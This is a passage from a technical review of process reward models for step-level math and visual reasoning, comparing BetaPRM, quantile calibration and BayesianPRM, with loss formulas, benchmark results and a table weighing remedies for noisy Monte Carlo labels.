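This is the formula for correlated completions with ρ = 1/(κ + 1). At N = 16, κ = 4 gives four times the binomial variance and κ = 40 gives 1.4 times. The binomial part covers sampling noise, so κ measures how much the true success rates vary among prefixes that the PRM cannot distinguish. It does not measure completer bias. If completions correct a certain kind of mistake nine times in ten, BetaPRM can learn a mean of 0.9 with high confidence for steps with that mistake.

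The full loss has a second term, 0.05 × |μ − K/N| × κ, which penalises confidence where the mean μ differs from the sampled fraction K/N. During training this term changes only κ, so it does not pull μ towards a noisy fraction. However, it also penalises confidence for differences caused by sampling noise, since at q = 0.5 and N = 16 even a perfect mean differs from K/N by 0.10 on average. Removing the term lowered best-of-16 accuracy by one point.

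To choose among 16 solutions, Li and colleagues average the step scores and subtract a penalty for the share of steps with high uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). They compare this with a standard PRM trained on the same soft labels, averaging over four benchmarks for problems with images:

| Base model | Gain on best-of-16 | VisualProcessBench, standard PRM | VisualProcessBench, BetaPRM |
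|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 1.3 points | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.5 points | 60.7 | 61.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.4 points | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.7 points | 62.2 | 62.9 |

BetaPRM finds wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM, as we would expect, because it does not correct completer bias. The best-of-16 gains are less certain than their consistency suggests. Two of the four benchmarks are small (the percentages imply 150 and 304 problems), so the four-point gain on OlympiadBench with InternVL2.5-8B is a difference of six problems. The team also chose the penalty and its cut-off from 15 combinations, while the standard PRM had no comparable settings to tune.

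The clearer benefit is in deciding when to stop sampling. The adaptive procedure begins with four solutions. It stops if the best solution's score minus its uncertainty margin is higher than every other solution's score plus its margin. Otherwise, it cuts a strong competitor before a doubtful step and samples four new continuations from there, up to 16 candidates in all. Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points on every benchmark with both base models tested. Without early stopping, accuracy stayed the same or fell. Stopping early probably helps because every extra candidate is another chance for the PRM to overrate a wrong solution.

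The learned κ seems to matter here. When the team replaced BetaPRM with a standard PRM and used √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower. This measure is always high for scores near 0.5, although a PRM can estimate with high confidence that a prefix succeeds half the time.

The method needs the raw counts. According to Li and colleagues, VisualPRM400K-v1.1 is the only public PRM dataset that includes them, so it would help if new datasets stored K and N as well as the labels.

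### Adjusting the scores for a weaker solver

A PRM can learn its labels perfectly and still overrate a solver that succeeds less often than the labelling model. To address this, Park and colleagues sample the solver's solutions to a set of validation questions, sample completions from every prefix with the same solver, and retrain the PRM's final layer on the new success fractions. The new layer's three outputs predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate for prefixes similar to the one being scored.

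For the quantile at level a, with y as the measured fraction and r as the prediction, the loss is

a(y − r) if y is at least r, and (1 − a)(r − y) if y is below r.

At a = 0.1, the loss is 0.27 for a prediction 0.3 too high and 0.03 for one 0.3 too low. Raising the prediction r slightly increases the loss by (1 − a) per unit for each y below r and reduces it by a per unit for each y above r, so the average loss is lowest where Pr(y < r) = a, which is when r is the a-quantile of y.

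Park and colleagues want a low quantile because they use the score to decide how many solutions to sample. Suppose that half the questions with a certain score have q = 0.8 and half have q = 0.2. If the average, 0.5, is used to aim for a 99% chance of at least one right answer, it leads to 7 attempts, which give the hard questions only a 79% chance. The 10% quantile, 0.2, leads to 21 attempts, which give both groups at least a 99% chance.

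Sampling error makes the low quantile too low in this method, because fractions estimated from eight completions are more spread out than the true success rates. If every prefix in a group had q = 0.5, the 10% quantile of K/8 would be 0.25, and the procedure would set the number of attempts at 17 when 7 would be enough. This error is on the safe side but wastes compute, and a larger N in the calibration set would reduce the error.

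Simpler corrections did not work well enough. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all the scores with a single parameter, so two prefixes with the same score always get the same correction. Quantile calibration uses the PRM's internal representation of the prefix, so it can correct two such prefixes differently. Park and colleagues report that it reduced calibration error more than the alternatives did, and that adaptive sampling with the calibrated scores saved compute at about the same accuracy. Ma and colleagues point out that the method fits each quantile separately, at levels fixed in advance, so the predicted 20% quantile can be lower than the 10% one. They propose learning the whole distribution with conditional optimal transport.

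Qiao and colleagues try to avoid collecting new completions for every solver. Their BayesianPRM has 20 output heads on one shared language model, each of which predicts a success rate. A fixed random network attached to each head keeps them from all learning the same function. The method has three steps:

1. Train the language model and the heads on 80% of the VisualPRM data with the usual cross-entropy.
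2. Freeze them, and use the counts in the other 20% to train a small network that weights the heads for each prefix. A head gets more weight where its prediction makes the recorded count more likely.
3. At test time, multiply the weight of each head by e^(−r/0.05), where r is its prediction, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and take the weighted average.

Step 2 addresses the PRM's own prediction errors. Its ideal weights are proportional to the binomial likelihood raised to the 20th power. For a count of 12 in 16, the likelihood of a head that predicts 0.75 is only 1.7 times that of a head that predicts 0.85, but raising it to the 20th power makes the ratio about 50,000. The rule treats 16 completions as if they were 320. Because the counts are not among the network's inputs, it has to average over similar prefixes, which should limit the effect of prefixes whose counts are far off by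 chance.

Step 3 is meant to correct for a weaker solver. Suppose three heads predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their weighted average is 0.81. After step 3, the lowest head has 97% of the weight and the score is 0.61. If the heads had predicted 0.82, 0.81 and 0.79, the score would have stayed at 0.81. The correction is therefore large only when the heads disagree.

Disagreement between heads indicates that a problem is unfamiliar, but it gives little information about the solver. If all 20 heads predict 0.9 on a familiar type of problem, BayesianPRM gives a score of about 0.9 even if the solver succeeds only 50% of the time. Quantile calibration would correct this error because it uses the solver's own results.

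With InternVL3-8B as the solver, BayesianPRM lowered the mean squared error of the scores from 0.209 to 0.173. Overestimates made up 85% of the remaining error, and the typical error was still about 0.42. Its best-of-16 accuracy averaged 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard PRM and 54.3% for majority voting. Leaving out the second or third step lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points on each benchmark, about as much as results varied between training runs.

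The same experiments retested BetaPRM. It averaged 55.7% on best-of-16, 0.7 points above the standard PRM, but its mean squared error was slightly worse, at 0.225. A PRM can evidently get better at choosing solutions without getting better at predicting their success rates.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Needed besides ordinary labels | Error addressed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
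| Consensus filtering (Zhang and colleagues) | Step verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter judge | Sampling error and completer bias | F1 from 40.1 to about 46; 73.5 with 1.5 million examples |
| SCAN (Ding and colleagues) | Success rate on each question | Completer bias | F1 of 59.1, against 56.5 for human labels |
| Noise-aware training | A 7-billion-parameter judge and three rounds of relabelling | Repairs by the completer, then minority errors of any kind | F1 from 30.4 to 57.4 |
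| BetaPRM (Li and colleagues) | Raw counts K and N | Sampling error, by modelling it | Best-of-16 up 1.3 to 3.4 points; up to 34% fewer tokens |
| Quantile calibration (Park and colleagues) | New completions from each solver | Mismatch between labelling model and solver | Lower calibration error; less compute at similar accuracy |
| BayesianPRM (Qiao and colleagues) | Raw counts, a fifth of them held out | Prediction error and overestimation | Squared error from 0.209 to 0.173; best-of-16 up 1.5 points |

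The last three rows can't be ranked against the first three because they concern different tasks. BetaPRM and BayesianPRM were tested on problems with images, and quantile calibration is meant to produce accurate probabilities, not to detect wrong steps.

The three F1 results are not directly comparable either, because the PRMs were trained on between 128,000 and 1.5 million examples and the uncorrected baselines differ by about ten points (40.1 for the Qwen team and 30.4 for the noise-aware paper). SCAN and noise-aware training score within two points of each other with training sets of similar size, but SCAN does not use a judge.

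Ding and colleagues tested SCAN and the Qwen team's filtered PRM on the same best-of-8 candidates. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, both PRMs averaged 70.1%. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote them, SCAN was ahead, 57.2% to 55.4%. The filtered PRM's 14-point lead on ProcessBench gave it no advantage in choosing solutions. The large judge may therefore not be worth using if the PRM only has to choose solutions, but there is good reason to use it if the PRM has to find where a solution goes wrong.

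None of these studies compares its remedy with a PRM trained on the same solutions with a larger N. If soft labels from 64 completions matched BetaPRM's gain on best-of-16, that would suggest the gain comes from handling sampling error, whereas no improvement from those labels would suggest it comes from κ.
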